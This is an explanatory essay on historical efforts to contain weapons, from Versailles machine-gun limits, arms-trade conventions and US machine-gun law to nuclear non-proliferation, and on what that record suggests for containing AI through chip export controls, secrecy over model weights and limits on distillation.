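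The MG 34 could serve as both a light and a heavy machine gun. One man could carry it and fire it from a folding bipod, or a crew could mount it on a tripod and fire long belts of ammunition. Soldiers swapped the hot barrel for a cool one, so the gun did not need a heavy water jacket.

The treaty was at best part of the reason for this design, though some histories of the gun attribute it to Germany's need to disguise a heavy machine gun as a light one. The treaty openly allowed 792 heavy guns, and any army would have liked a single weapon that was easier to make and carry. Inspectors would have found it awkward to count a gun that fitted both categories, but they had been gone for years by the time the MG 34 appeared.

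The limits were legally in force for about fifteen years, but inspectors were in Germany for only the first seven. In March 1935 Hitler brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. The Council of the League of Nations condemned this the following month, with only Denmark abstaining. Germany rejected the resolution, and no government used force to uphold the treaty.

The Allies had also weakened their case. In 1919 they had described German disarmament as one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments, but no general reduction followed. German governments cited this failure for years, and many people in Britain found the argument persuasive. This made it harder to justify a war over limits that the other powers had never accepted for themselves.

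The treaty held Germany back for a time. An army of 100,000 men with a few thousand machine guns, even counting the hidden ones, could not have fought France in 1925. But the treaty did much less to delay the design of a new gun, because a small team of engineers could work abroad. The main delay was in training men and building factories, and Germany made up enough of that delay to invade Poland four and a half years after Hitler's announcement.

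### The conventions of St Germain and Geneva

The war also left the victors with huge stocks of surplus weapons. In September 1919, 23 governments signed an agreement at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, near Paris, to stop them from spreading. Under the *Convention for the Control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (UK Treaty Series, 1919), the signatories would forbid exports of machine guns, artillery, grenades and modern rifles, whole or in parts, unless the buyer was a signatory government. Each would publish a yearly report on the exports it had licensed, and an office under the League of Nations would collect the reports.

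The convention extended the Brussels Act's prohibited zone in Africa and restricted other firearms there as well. The new zone covered all of Africa except Algeria, Libya and South Africa. It also included Persia, the Caucasus south of the mountains, Arabia, the mainland Asian territories of the former Ottoman Empire, and the waters from the Red Sea to the Persian Gulf. Another article forbade exports to any country that refused the "tutelage" of the power placed over it.

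The convention's colonial purpose is clear from the agreements signed with it. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi* (1920) was a bill to approve the convention and two other agreements signed on the same day, which revised the Berlin and Brussels Acts and regulated the sale of spirits in Africa.

The convention failed as a general control on the arms trade because the main exporters would not commit to it. A government that applied the convention could not sell to countries outside it, and would lose those customers to any rival that had not joined. The United States declined to ratify, partly because it did not want to cut off Latin American governments that had stayed out, and other exporters were unwilling to go ahead without the United States. The UK Parliament's *Convention for the control of the Trade in Arms and Ammunition*, a treaty record, lists ratifications by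 China and Brazil but gives no date for the convention coming into force. The colonial powers nevertheless agreed informally to honour its terms, so the rules were more effective against colonial subjects than against the trade between states.

The League tried again at Geneva in May and June 1925. According to The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), 44 delegations took part, 26 of them with authority to sign. The new convention dropped the ban on selling to outsiders. Instead, governments would license exports of military weapons, allow sales only with the approval of the buyer's government, and publish figures regularly.

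States without arms industries objected that all their machine-gun purchases would be published, while France or Britain could buy from its own factories without telling anyone. This was a strong objection, because a neighbour could use the figures to calculate how many guns a small country had. The importing states demanded that the rules cover manufacture too, but the exporters promised only to study private manufacture later. The convention never received enough ratifications to take effect, and the conference's lasting achievement was the separate protocol on gas.

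Sporting guns caused another difficulty because many could also be used in war. The 1919 convention left each exporter to judge from a shipment's size and destination how the buyer meant to use it, so an exporter that wanted a sale could easily decide that the rifles were for hunting. An official commentary in the Qatar Digital Library's *Conference for the Supervision of the International Trade in Arms and Ammunition* (1925) criticized a later draft for still giving exporters a "somewhat vague responsibility" of this kind.

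Governments inside the prohibited zone had a more basic complaint. Persia was a sovereign member of the League, and the zone put it in the same position as a colony. The British papers in the Qatar Digital Library's *Arms Traffic Convention* include Persia's request to leave the zone, as well as officials' concerns about private dealers moving guns from Russia to India through Persia. The Persian delegates left the Geneva conference in protest because the special zone at sea still included the Persian Gulf. Ethiopia, which had joined the League in 1923, persuaded the conference to exclude it from the zone, but British export rules continued to single it out.

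The idea of special zones lasted longer than either convention. *Zoning Control* traces it through the League's discussions of slavery and the arms trade and into the early years of the United Nations.

### Taxing and registering American machine guns

Before 1934, federal law let Americans buy machine guns much as they bought shotguns. The best-known model was the Thompson, a hand-held gun that fired pistol cartridges and went on sale in 1921. Armies bought few of them at first, but criminal gangs liked them. In 1929 gunmen with Thompsons and shotguns murdered seven men in a Chicago garage.

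In the National Firearms Act of 1934, Congress imposed a $200 tax, roughly the price of a new Thompson, on making or transferring a machine gun, and required owners to register their guns. It chose a tax because the government's lawyers doubted that it had the power to ban the guns outright. The Act also covered other weapons, including sawn-off shotguns. In a 2025 filing quoted by the gun-control groups Everytown, Brady and Giffords (2026), the Justice Department said that Congress was aiming at "particularly dangerous and easily concealable weapons" that criminals could readily use.

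Congress never raised the tax, and inflation has made it far less of a deterrent. In 1986 Congress barred private citizens from owning any machine gun that had not been lawfully registered by May of that year, but let them keep trading the registered ones. Collectors now often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a gun that would cost an army a small fraction of that. In January 2026 the tax fell to zero for silencers and most other weapons under the Act, but the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) still collects it on machine guns.

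ATF also keeps the register, which began on note cards. ATF's *Data & Statistics* puts the total at about 2.38 million machine guns in June 2025. That includes guns that belong to police forces and dealers, guns that have left the country, and war trophies that no longer fire. Private people may legally buy only about 235,000 of them, roughly a tenth, from each other, and some of those may not work either.

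The number of registered machine guns in American states has nonetheless risen, from 638,260 in February 2018 (ATF, *National Firearms Act Registered Weapons by State*, 2018) to 782,958 in May 2024 (ATF, *Firearms Commerce in the United States*, 2024). Since civilians can't add new guns to the total, most of this 23 per cent growth must come from police forces, manufacturers and dealers.

### Crimes with registered guns

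Criminals seem to use registered machine guns very rarely. In 2023 ATF traced 129 machine guns among 22,973 crime guns from Illinois, and 40 among 3,487 from Massachusetts, according to *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), in which 17 state attorneys general argued against a change to the rules. These totals are small, even though they count registered and illegal machine guns together. The attorneys general also point out that ATF's main tables of guns that police recovered and traced have no category for machine guns, but a missing category is weak evidence.

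The register is probably only part of the explanation. Someone who pays for an expensive gun, submits fingerprints and waits for approval is unlikely to be planning a robbery. But the law also keeps cheap new machine guns out of shops, where less patient buyers might otherwise buy them.

Authorized owners also lose machine guns. ATF traced 208 machine guns that police recovered in crimes between 2019 and 2023 to law-enforcement agencies. Licensed gun businesses reported 59 machine guns stolen between 2017 and 2021.

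In July 2026 ATF proposed to relax the rules for military contractors left with weapons that the government has rejected or no longer wants. Contractors must currently destroy or export these weapons, or ask ATF for special permission to register them. The new rule would let them register the weapons within 15 days of learning that the contract no longer covered them. The attorneys general fear that contractors would deliberately produce too many and store them unregistered, where thieves might find them. The rule would not repeal the 1986 ban on new machine guns for private citizens, so its direct effect on civilian ownership would probably be small.

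### Conversion devices

The register works less well against people who make their own machine guns. A semi-automatic gun uses the energy of each shot to load the next, but it fires only once per pull of the trigger. Small devices can override this limit, including the "switch", which fits certain pistols, and another type that goes inside AR-15-pattern rifles. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* explains that the law counts such a device as a machine gun even when it is not attached to a gun.

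Police recovered and ATF traced 658 suspected devices in 2019, 148 in 2020, 1,542 in 2021, 2,924 in 2022 and 5,816 in 2023. ATF attributes the rise both to more devices and to police learning to recognise them. CBS News reports that ATF also added a separate category for the devices in 2023, and that police had previously recorded a converted pistol simply as a pistol.

North Dakota, one of the least populous states, also accounted for an oddly large number of devices over the five years: 980, almost as many as Texas. A few large seizures could explain this, and they would make the national total a poor measure of how many people carry the devices. But the rise is too steep to be explained by paperwork alone, and local figures have also risen. Chicago police recovered 81 devices in 2020 and 604 in 2024, according to ATF.

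Making a device with a 3D printer and a design file takes little skill and no training as a gunsmith. In 2021 investigators in Wisconsin searched the basement of a man with a previous felony conviction and found 3D printers, design files and several devices for AR-15 rifles. Illegally making or owning a device carries up to ten years in prison. Even so, in an ATF press release (2026), an ATF official called the spread of the devices one of law enforcement's top concerns, after agents had seized more than 80 from one suspect in North Carolina.

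Some officials have therefore turned to the companies that make the guns being converted. In December 2024 Minnesota's attorney general sued Glock, alleging that its pistols are too easy to convert to automatic fire. A manufacturer is much easier to find than thousands of people with 3D printers, though a new design would not affect the pistols already in circulation.

### Controlling a state and controlling a citizen

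The Allies enforced the limits on Germany, whose government wanted to escape them. Their inspectors could count guns in barracks and close a factory, but they could not stay permanently or follow German engineers to Switzerland. Under the trade conventions, each exporting country would have policed its own merchants and could have counted the licences it issued. The conventions did not provide for counting the guns that states made for themselves.

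The American government needed no foreign rival's agreement to pass its law, and it had permanent police and courts to enforce it. Private owners could break the law, but they could not repudiate it, as Hitler did the treaty, or walk out of the negotiations, as Persia did. This helps explain why the American controls have lasted more than ninety years.

A state also needs many more guns than a private person to be dangerous. Germany could hide a few thousand machine guns in the 1920s and still be too weak for a European war, so the limits could be useful even if Germany broke them to some extent. An American criminal needs only one conversion device, and criminals with a few thousand of these devices can do a great deal of harm in a country's cities.

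## What the lasting cases have in common

Few earlier efforts to restrict a weapon have lasted as long as the American law on machine guns, which has been in force for ninety years. The table lists the main cases. When states ban a weapon by treaty, each of them both has the weapon and could be attacked with it.

| Case | Holder | Target | Means | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
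| Greek fire | Byzantine emperors | Arab fleets and other rivals | Secrecy, denial | About 500 years, or 150 if the Arabs learned the secret | Decline of the Byzantine fleet |
| Crossbow canon, 1139 | Catholic Church | Armies fighting Christians | Use ban | At most 46 years, in France only | Rulers ignored it |
| Papal arms embargo | Popes and councils | Muslim states, above all Egypt | Denial | Over 300 years, with constant leaks | Political change in Europe |
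| Saltpetre controls | Song China | Northern neighbours | Denial, secrecy | At most 60 years | Jin conquest of the north |
| Gun controls, 1607 | Tokugawa shoguns | Japanese lords and villagers | Licences, partial relinquishment | About 250 years | Perry's arrival and rearmament |
| Fulton's submarine | Fulton, under contract to Britain | France and others | Secrecy | About two years of paid silence | Britain stopped paying |
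| Dundonald's smoke | Dundonald and the British government | All rivals | Secrecy | Nearly a century | Publication in 1908 |
| Mitrailleuse | France | Prussia | Secrecy | About five years | Use in war, 1870 |
| Exploding bullets, 1868 | 19 states | Each other | Use ban | To 1914 as written; a narrower rule survives | Air war |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Signatories | Each other | Use ban | 127 years so far | Still in force |
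| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Signatories | Each other | Use ban | Five years | It expired |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Signatories | Each other | Use ban | 16 years | First World War |
| Gas, 1925 | Signatories | Each other | Use ban | Between Europe's main armies, through 1945 | Still in force, with serious breaches |
| Brussels Act, 1890 | 17 governments | Africans | Denial | About 22 years | First World War |
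| Versailles limits | Allies | Germany | Denial, inspection | 15 years, seven with inspectors | Hitler's repudiation |
| Machine-gun law, 1934 | United States | Its citizens | Tax, register, closed market | 92 years so far | Still in force |

Five of these efforts lasted for generations and clearly affected who had the weapon or how people used it: Greek fire, the Tokugawa controls, the ban on expanding bullets, the 1925 ban on gas and the American law. Lasting a long time does not by itself show that an effort worked. The papal embargo lasted longer than most of these five without ending the trade, and Dundonald kept his secret for decades without delaying gas warfare.

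### Seven explanations

Greek fire suggests that a weapon is easiest to contain when few people know how to make it, because leaks are less likely. But secrecy can't stop someone else from having the same idea, and later inventors built submarines despite Fulton's silence.

Tacit knowledge can protect a weapon from being copied even after a leak. It may explain why the Bulgars never reproduced the siphons they captured, though they also had no navy. It gave the matchlock almost no protection in Japan, where sword-makers already had much of the skill they needed. The Jin acquired the knowledge by capturing the craftsmen who had it.

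Scarcity helped the Brussels Act because most African rulers had to import their cartridges. Egypt depended just as much on foreign timber and iron, yet Italian merchants kept supplying it. Scarcity therefore helps contain a weapon only if all the suppliers refuse to sell. The Brussels powers did so with most African rulers but not with Menelik.

Armies easily gave up expanding bullets because ordinary bullets served them at least as well. Low military value can't explain why Greek fire stayed contained, since the Byzantines prized it and their enemies feared it. Low military value can also be temporary. Bombs dropped from balloons were nearly useless in 1899, and governments lost interest in the ban on them as aircraft improved.

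A clear rule helped to keep gas off European battlefields in the Second World War, but clarity alone does not make a ban last. The canon of 1139 was also easy to understand, and commanders ignored it.

The shogunate was a strong enforcer and stayed in power for two and a half centuries. The Allies were far stronger than Germany in 1920, but their inspectors left after seven years.

Japan could also let its guns age without much risk. Britain could have done without submarines in 1899, but France was unwilling to give them up. A state that is comfortable without a weapon can give it up alone, but a treaty requires other states to agree.

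None of the seven explanations covers all five lasting cases, mainly because the governments involved had different aims. A state can keep even a very valuable weapon to itself, but only while its rivals cannot make or buy an equivalent. States that renounce a weapon together must lose little by giving it up, and must be able to recognise and respond to a breach. A government that restricts its own subjects needs police or officials to keep enforcing the restriction for decades.

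This is a reasonable reading of the table, but the table is a weak test of it. With sixteen cases and seven explanations, a combination that fits is easy to find once the outcomes are known. The cases also overlap, since the 1925 gas ban grew out of the failure of the earlier one.

### Scharre and Lamberth's count

Scharre and Lamberth offer a larger sample. Their 2022 paper ends with a table of attempts at arms control from ancient India to the twenty-first century, with a verdict and a motive for each. Fourteen entries fall in its first two blocks, which run to 1907:

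- Four successes: the Tokugawa gun controls, a 1675 agreement on poisoned bullets, the ban on expanding bullets, and the general ban on poison adopted at The Hague.
- Three failures: the crossbow canon, the ban on gas shells and the ban on bombing undefended towns.
- Two short-lived rules: Henry VIII's gun law and the ban on bombs from balloons.
- Two mixed or superseded rules: the St Petersburg Declaration and the general ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury.
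- Three unknown: the ancient Hindu rules on poisoned or barbed arrows, concealed weapons and fire-tipped weapons.

The least familiar success is the Strasbourg Agreement of 1675, in which France and the Holy Roman Empire promised not to use poisoned bullets for the rest of the Franco-Dutch War. It is the earliest known international agreement against poisoned weapons. But it had to last only about four years, and poisoned bullets gave armies little advantage over plain ones, which could already kill.

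Four of the eleven entries with a known outcome are successes (36 per cent). The Japanese entry is the most doubtful. Scharre and Lamberth follow Noel Perrin in writing that the shogunate "effectively prohibited production", but the output of the Sakai workshops contradicts his account. If Japan moves to the mixed group, the successes fall to three (27 per cent). Scharre and Lamberth could fairly defend the policy as a success because the shoguns wanted political control, the motive given in their table, and kept it for 250 years, but this would not support the claim that Japan gave up making guns.

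Other choices about how to count the cases change the success rate just as much, so the rate is not worth much as evidence. The table counts the ban on poison as a success even though armies used poison gas on a huge scale from 1915. Anyone who regards gas as poison would have to call that entry a failure too, which leaves two successes in eleven. Scharre and Lamberth also place two failed efforts to restrict submarines, which began in 1899 and 1907, in a later block with the treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. If those two are added to the eleven, and Japan is the only entry to change category, there are three successes in thirteen, or 23 per cent.

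The motives are more informative. Six of the eleven rated entries were attempts to prevent unnecessary suffering, of which three succeeded, two had mixed results and one failed. The other five were attempts to keep political control or protect civilians, and only Japan's succeeded. If Japan is recoded, the only successes left are rules against cruel wounds. Those rules usually put an army at little disadvantage, because it could disable the same enemy with another weapon.

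The selection of cases also shapes the result. Scharre and Lamberth generally define arms control as agreements between states, but they include the orders of the shogun and Henry VIII, which were domestic laws. Greek fire is missing because the emperors relied on secrecy and didn't seek an agreement. The omission of the Brussels Act is harder to explain, since it was a treaty and the table includes later agreements among suppliers, such as the Australia Group. Scharre and Lamberth also leave out Versailles, although they acknowledge that some definitions cover disarmament imposed on a defeated state. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the early entries about shared rules, but very little about keeping a weapon from someone who wants it.

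### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain success through two conditions. Arms control is desirable to a state when the weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. A weapon can be horrible in this sense because it wounds cruelly, kills indiscriminately, or threatens the political order or the stability of relations between rivals. Arms control is feasible when four things are true:

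- The states know exactly what is forbidden.
- Their forces can obey the rule in practice.
- Each state can find out whether the others are obeying.
- Few states have to agree.

The framework builds on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts lists six features that make a weapon easier or harder to regulate, including how new it is, how widely armies have deployed it and whether military doctors can treat the wounds. Crootof lists eight factors that affect outright bans, including which countries join. Both regard effectiveness as perhaps the most important factor.

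Scharre and Lamberth agree, but they don't think military value is the only factor. They point out that even the threat of gas forces soldiers into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot. In their view, most states still avoid gas because the suffering it causes and the danger of retaliation in kind outweigh this advantage.

Fear of retaliation can lead an army to give up a weapon without any agreement. In the First World War, some German soldiers carried bayonets with a saw edge on the back for cutting wood. Reports spread that British and French troops were torturing and killing prisoners captured with these bayonets, and Germany withdrew them. They had little value as weapons, and the German army could simply issue a different bayonet.

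The four parts of feasibility can also compensate for one another. The Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had complicated rules about missiles and launchers, but only two governments had to agree. The rules covered what each side built or deployed in peacetime, when satellites could check compliance and no commander risked losing a battle by obeying them. Legal status seems to matter much less. The Australia Group has lasted without a binding treaty, while armies broke the gas ban in 1915 even though it was legally binding.

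The framework fits the older cases quite well, since armies could obey the ban on expanding bullets far more easily than submarine crews could obey the rule on merchant ships. It is less useful for predicting success, because governments discover a weapon's value by using it, and nobody has a way to measure that value against the weapon's horribleness. Scharre and Lamberth admit that judgments of horribleness are "not always logical". In 1995, for example, states banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, although killing the same soldiers is lawful. The framework would fit even if that ban collapsed, since one could then say that the lasers had been more valuable than they looked.

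It also applies poorly when the target has not agreed to anything. Arab navies went without siphons for Greek fire, but not because they had judged the weapon too horrible. Scharre and Lamberth treat agreements among suppliers separately and say these at best slow a technology's natural spread. The result depends heavily on whether outsiders can make the weapon themselves or buy civilian parts for it. Scharre and Lamberth contrast nuclear weapons, which are hard to build, with drones, whose rapid spread has undermined a 1987 agreement on missile exports.

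### Whether someone always builds it

These cases bear on a larger disagreement about whether people can leave a useful technology unbuilt. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technology completion conjecture, which Anders Sandberg quotes in the Oxford paper *Differential Technology Development*. According to the conjecture, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide.

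*Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the claim to every capability that the laws of physics allow. Sandberg points out that this can't be strictly true, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite. There must therefore be fairly simple machines that nobody will build. He thinks this objection misses the point, because a civilisation needs only the ability to do the important things.

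Sandberg's examples include the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991. Workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so the delay had other causes. Greek fire fits the same pattern, since armies again sprayed burning liquid in the First World War, some seven centuries after the Byzantines lost the siphon.

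One argument for the conjecture is that containment fails if even one government builds a weapon. Suppose building the weapon would be a mistake, and each of *n* governments independently has a probability *p* of deciding to build it anyway. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, that is about 23 per cent for five governments and 92 per cent for fifty. Sandberg calls this the unilateralist's curse, and notes that governments can reduce it by sharing information and coordinating. The calculation assumes that governments decide independently, but one that sees its rivals abstain may feel less need to build.

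Sandberg surveyed bans, most of them on civilian technologies, and concluded that none was fully effective. He found that bans work best when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority both decides on the ban and enforces it. They tend to fail against things that people can make cheaply in small, hidden places. Conversion devices for pistols are a good example. Expanding bullets are just as easy to make, but armies had little reason to want them.

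Even an imperfect restriction can have lasting effects. Since 1952 an American law has let the government keep patents secret when publication would harm national security. Sandberg cites research that secrecy orders under this law reduced later inventions based on the secret ones, even after officials lifted the orders. This is better evidence than most of the older cases that secrecy can cause delay, because researchers can compare many patents rather than guess about one weapon.

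Matthijs Maas is more hopeful about restraint. In his Verfassungsblog essay, he argues that states have held back more often than their rational interests would suggest or people at the time expected. His examples include aircraft with nuclear engines and "death dust" (radioactive material for use as a weapon), which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned. The reasons include fear of accidents, treaty commitments and quarrels between departments. He concludes that governments can sometimes influence such reasons.

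Many of Maas's cases need closer study before they can support this conclusion. He called his list of about 160 candidates preliminary and said that many needed much more analysis. He credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and Sandberg also counts the 1977 treaty on weather weapons among the more successful bans. But the treaty may have restrained very little, because, according to Sandberg, cloud seeding was limited and unreliable and nobody has yet made weather modification militarily useful.

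Maas also lists a 250-year Tokugawa "firearms ban", which the village gun counts contradict. Sandberg is wary of similar stories about China's long ban on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing. Evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban is scant, and the story may come more from Europeans trying to explain why the empire seemed backward. The very long prohibitions that make attractive examples often turn out to be shorter, narrower or less deliberate than their reputation suggests.

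AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is a stricter and much shorter list. When last updated in October 2023, it had three investigated cases: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. Weapons appeared only among the plausible cases the project had not yet examined. The list is short partly because the project had done little work and partly because its test is demanding, so it doesn't refute Maas. But his claim that restraint is common is still only a promising hypothesis.

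The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The completion conjecture sets no deadline, so it allows for a delay of five hundred years. It also concerns whether anyone obtains a capability, not how many states have it or whether they use it, so it would hold even if only two governments had a weapon and neither ever fired it. Maas's abandoned projects contradict it only if nobody ever returns to them. A ruler worried about the next war, or even the next century, can learn very little from the conjecture about whether containment is worth trying.

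### Nuclear weapons as a check

Nuclear weapons are a later and much better documented case. When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 states to have the bomb within a few decades, according to Scharre and Lamberth. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states in 2026: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

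Containment has limited the number of states with nuclear weapons much better than the size of their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 9,745 warheads were available for potential military use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. China's arsenal, at around 620 warheads, is growing fastest, according to Anadolu's *81 years after first atomic test, AI increases nuclear risks* (2026).

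The forecasts of 25 or 30 nuclear-armed states may have been wrong, so the gap between them and the actual nine does not measure the treaty's effect. The forecasts were not absurd, given the thirty-odd programmes that Maas counts. Some states also stopped for reasons that had little to do with the treaty. South Africa dismantled its bombs before it joined in 1991, as the Cold War and apartheid rule were ending. Scharre and Lamberth credit the treaty with helping to contain Syria, but Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor there in 2007.

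Of the possible explanations, the nuclear case most strongly supports scarce materials. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large, costly plants that are hard to hide. Sandberg considers this luck, since a chain reaction might not have needed rare ingredients. Governments failed to keep the basic science secret, but they could still restrict materials, processes and key components. Tacit knowledge probably added only some delay, as in the Soviet case.

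Low military value does not explain why limits on nuclear weapons have lasted, because the states that hold these weapons keep them to deter enemies. The evidence that a clear line helped is mixed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty clearly limits legitimate holders to the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967. But it also gives other members access to civilian nuclear power, and a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, so inspectors have to watch a boundary that is much less obvious than "no gas".

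Strong enforcers mattered, although they often worked outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sandberg thinks that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has depended more on political pressure than on law. In the 1970s, for instance, the United States pressed South Korea to drop a nuclear weapons programme by threatening the alliance that protected it. Pressure worked less well on governments that were willing to accept the consequences. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it before testing a bomb in 2006.

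South Korea could give up its attempt to build a bomb because it still had American protection. West Germany and Japan also had the industry to build a bomb, but they could accept the risk of going without one because they relied on the same protection. An alliance is less dependable than the sea that protected Tokugawa Japan, because an ally that stops believing the promise of protection may decide that it needs a bomb after all.

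## Whether the record applies to artificial intelligence

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this history to argue both that nobody can contain the technology and that people dismiss restraint too quickly. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later chief executive of Microsoft AI, comes close to holding both views. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from his book *The Coming Wave*, he writes that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" and yet "must be possible". In an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, he said that technology "has never been contained", citing stone tools, fire, the printing press and electricity. These all had many peaceful uses, whereas Greek fire and nuclear weapons, which few states acquired, had almost none. His generalisation is too broad for weapons, but it may hold for AI, which, like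 electricity, has many peaceful uses.

Suleyman also uses the word "containment" loosely. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports that he counts aircraft as a success because strict licensing has made them very safe. But licensing made aircraft safe as they spread, without limiting who could have them, and almost any country can buy an airliner. Making AI safe as it spreads is probably more realistic than restricting it to a few countries or companies. Air University's review, *The Coming Wave*, objects that he overstates the threat and proposes remedies he admits are unrealistic.

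Matthijs Maas's Verfassungsblog essay makes the more limited claim that restraint should be available as a backup, and warns that the older cases offer no blueprint. He says technologies were easier to abandon when they needed years of work with no profitable product along the way, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. He thinks these conditions are weak or missing for AI. AI research has had long delays before, though not out of caution. In the early 1990s an American defence agency cancelled a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

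Scharre and Lamberth consider only military AI. They think states probably can't ban all of it, because the technology has many civilian uses, but might forbid particular applications. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement resembles the ban on expanding bullets in that neither side gave up much, but a captured cartridge is much easier to check than another country's software.

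Others want to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost all mental tasks. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for such a ban. The ban would be harder to apply than "no gas", though it sounds as simple, because soldiers could recognise gas, while there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

### Chips and export controls

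Scarce materials have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and AI has a partial equivalent in advanced chips. Companies train their largest models on many thousands of these chips at once. In his notes on Suleyman's book, Théophile Gervet describes a short chain of suppliers: Nvidia in the United States, the manufacturer TSMC in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking equipment. Governments could use these choke points to slow progress and gain time, and they would have far fewer firms to control than the rifle suppliers' cartel of 1890 did. The United States has required licences to export the best chips to China since 2022.

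Recent criminal cases suggest that many chips have reached China anyway. In October 2026 American authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, on charges, not yet tested in court, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of hardware to China. According to the indictment, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), he told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore, which needed no licence, and then had freight companies send them on to China. One order of 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held the usual eight.

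In a much larger case, prosecutors accuse people at the server company Super Micro of diverting to China about $2.5 billion worth of servers that it had sold to a firm in Bangkok. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that they allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real Nvidia products and put them on dummy servers to fool compliance officers. The Super Micro co-founder among the accused pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

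Engadget also cites a Bloomberg report that US officials think smugglers have taken at least 115,000 restricted chips into China. That number matches the planned capacity of a group of data centres in western China, so it may be partly a guess based on their size.

Enforcement has been slow. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 but did not inspect it until June 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, a Malaysian subsidiary reportedly kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, though Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants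 in six chip-smuggling investigations, but nobody knows what share of the smugglers they are.

Chinese companies could also use the chips without importing them, by renting computing power. The Commerce Department had advised that such rentals were not exports, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A senator's letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, trained models in overseas data centres.

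A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold is roughly the full power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Brazil, and the three countries that appear in the smuggling cases, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

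It is too early to tell whether the rule works, but it will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipping, where customs officers can inspect the goods. The rule requires suppliers to find out who ultimately owns the customers of a foreign data centre and to keep records of the answers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The chip controls share a weakness with the Brussels Act, which is that the supplier wants to sell. Nvidia has lobbied for looser rules, and in 2025 the Trump administration let it sell its previous-generation H200 chips to China. Nvidia says Chinese buyers do not need to smuggle because the Chinese company Huawei is making progress with its own chips. The smuggling is evidence against this, since people rarely risk twenty years in prison to supply something their customers can easily buy at home.

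The controls therefore probably do deny Chinese developers some computing power, though nobody can say how many months this has cost them.

### Secrecy and copying

A trained AI model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model. The Bulgars who captured Greek fire at Mesembria had a limited supply of the liquid, but a stolen model would not be used up. The thieves would still lack some of the tacit knowledge behind the model, such as which experiments had failed and how to choose the training data, so they might not be able to build a better one.

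Much of the basic method was never secret. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Companies have since become more guarded, and in 2023 OpenAI withheld the details of how it built GPT-4.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, went on to run Safe Superintelligence, and Suleyman founded a second AI company before he joined Microsoft. The Byzantine emperors reportedly kept the people who knew the secret of Greek fire in the capital. An AI company cannot confine its staff, and California law generally lets employees leave for a competitor.

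Developers can also copy some of a rival's work without stealing a file or hiring anyone. They can use distillation, which means collecting answers from a strong model and training their own to imitate them. Willison notes that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". A company can look for suspicious customers, but it can't sell the service without letting customers see the answers.

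### How long the best models stay ahead

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Comparing these open-weight models with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers, gives a rough measure of how long only a few developers have a new capability.

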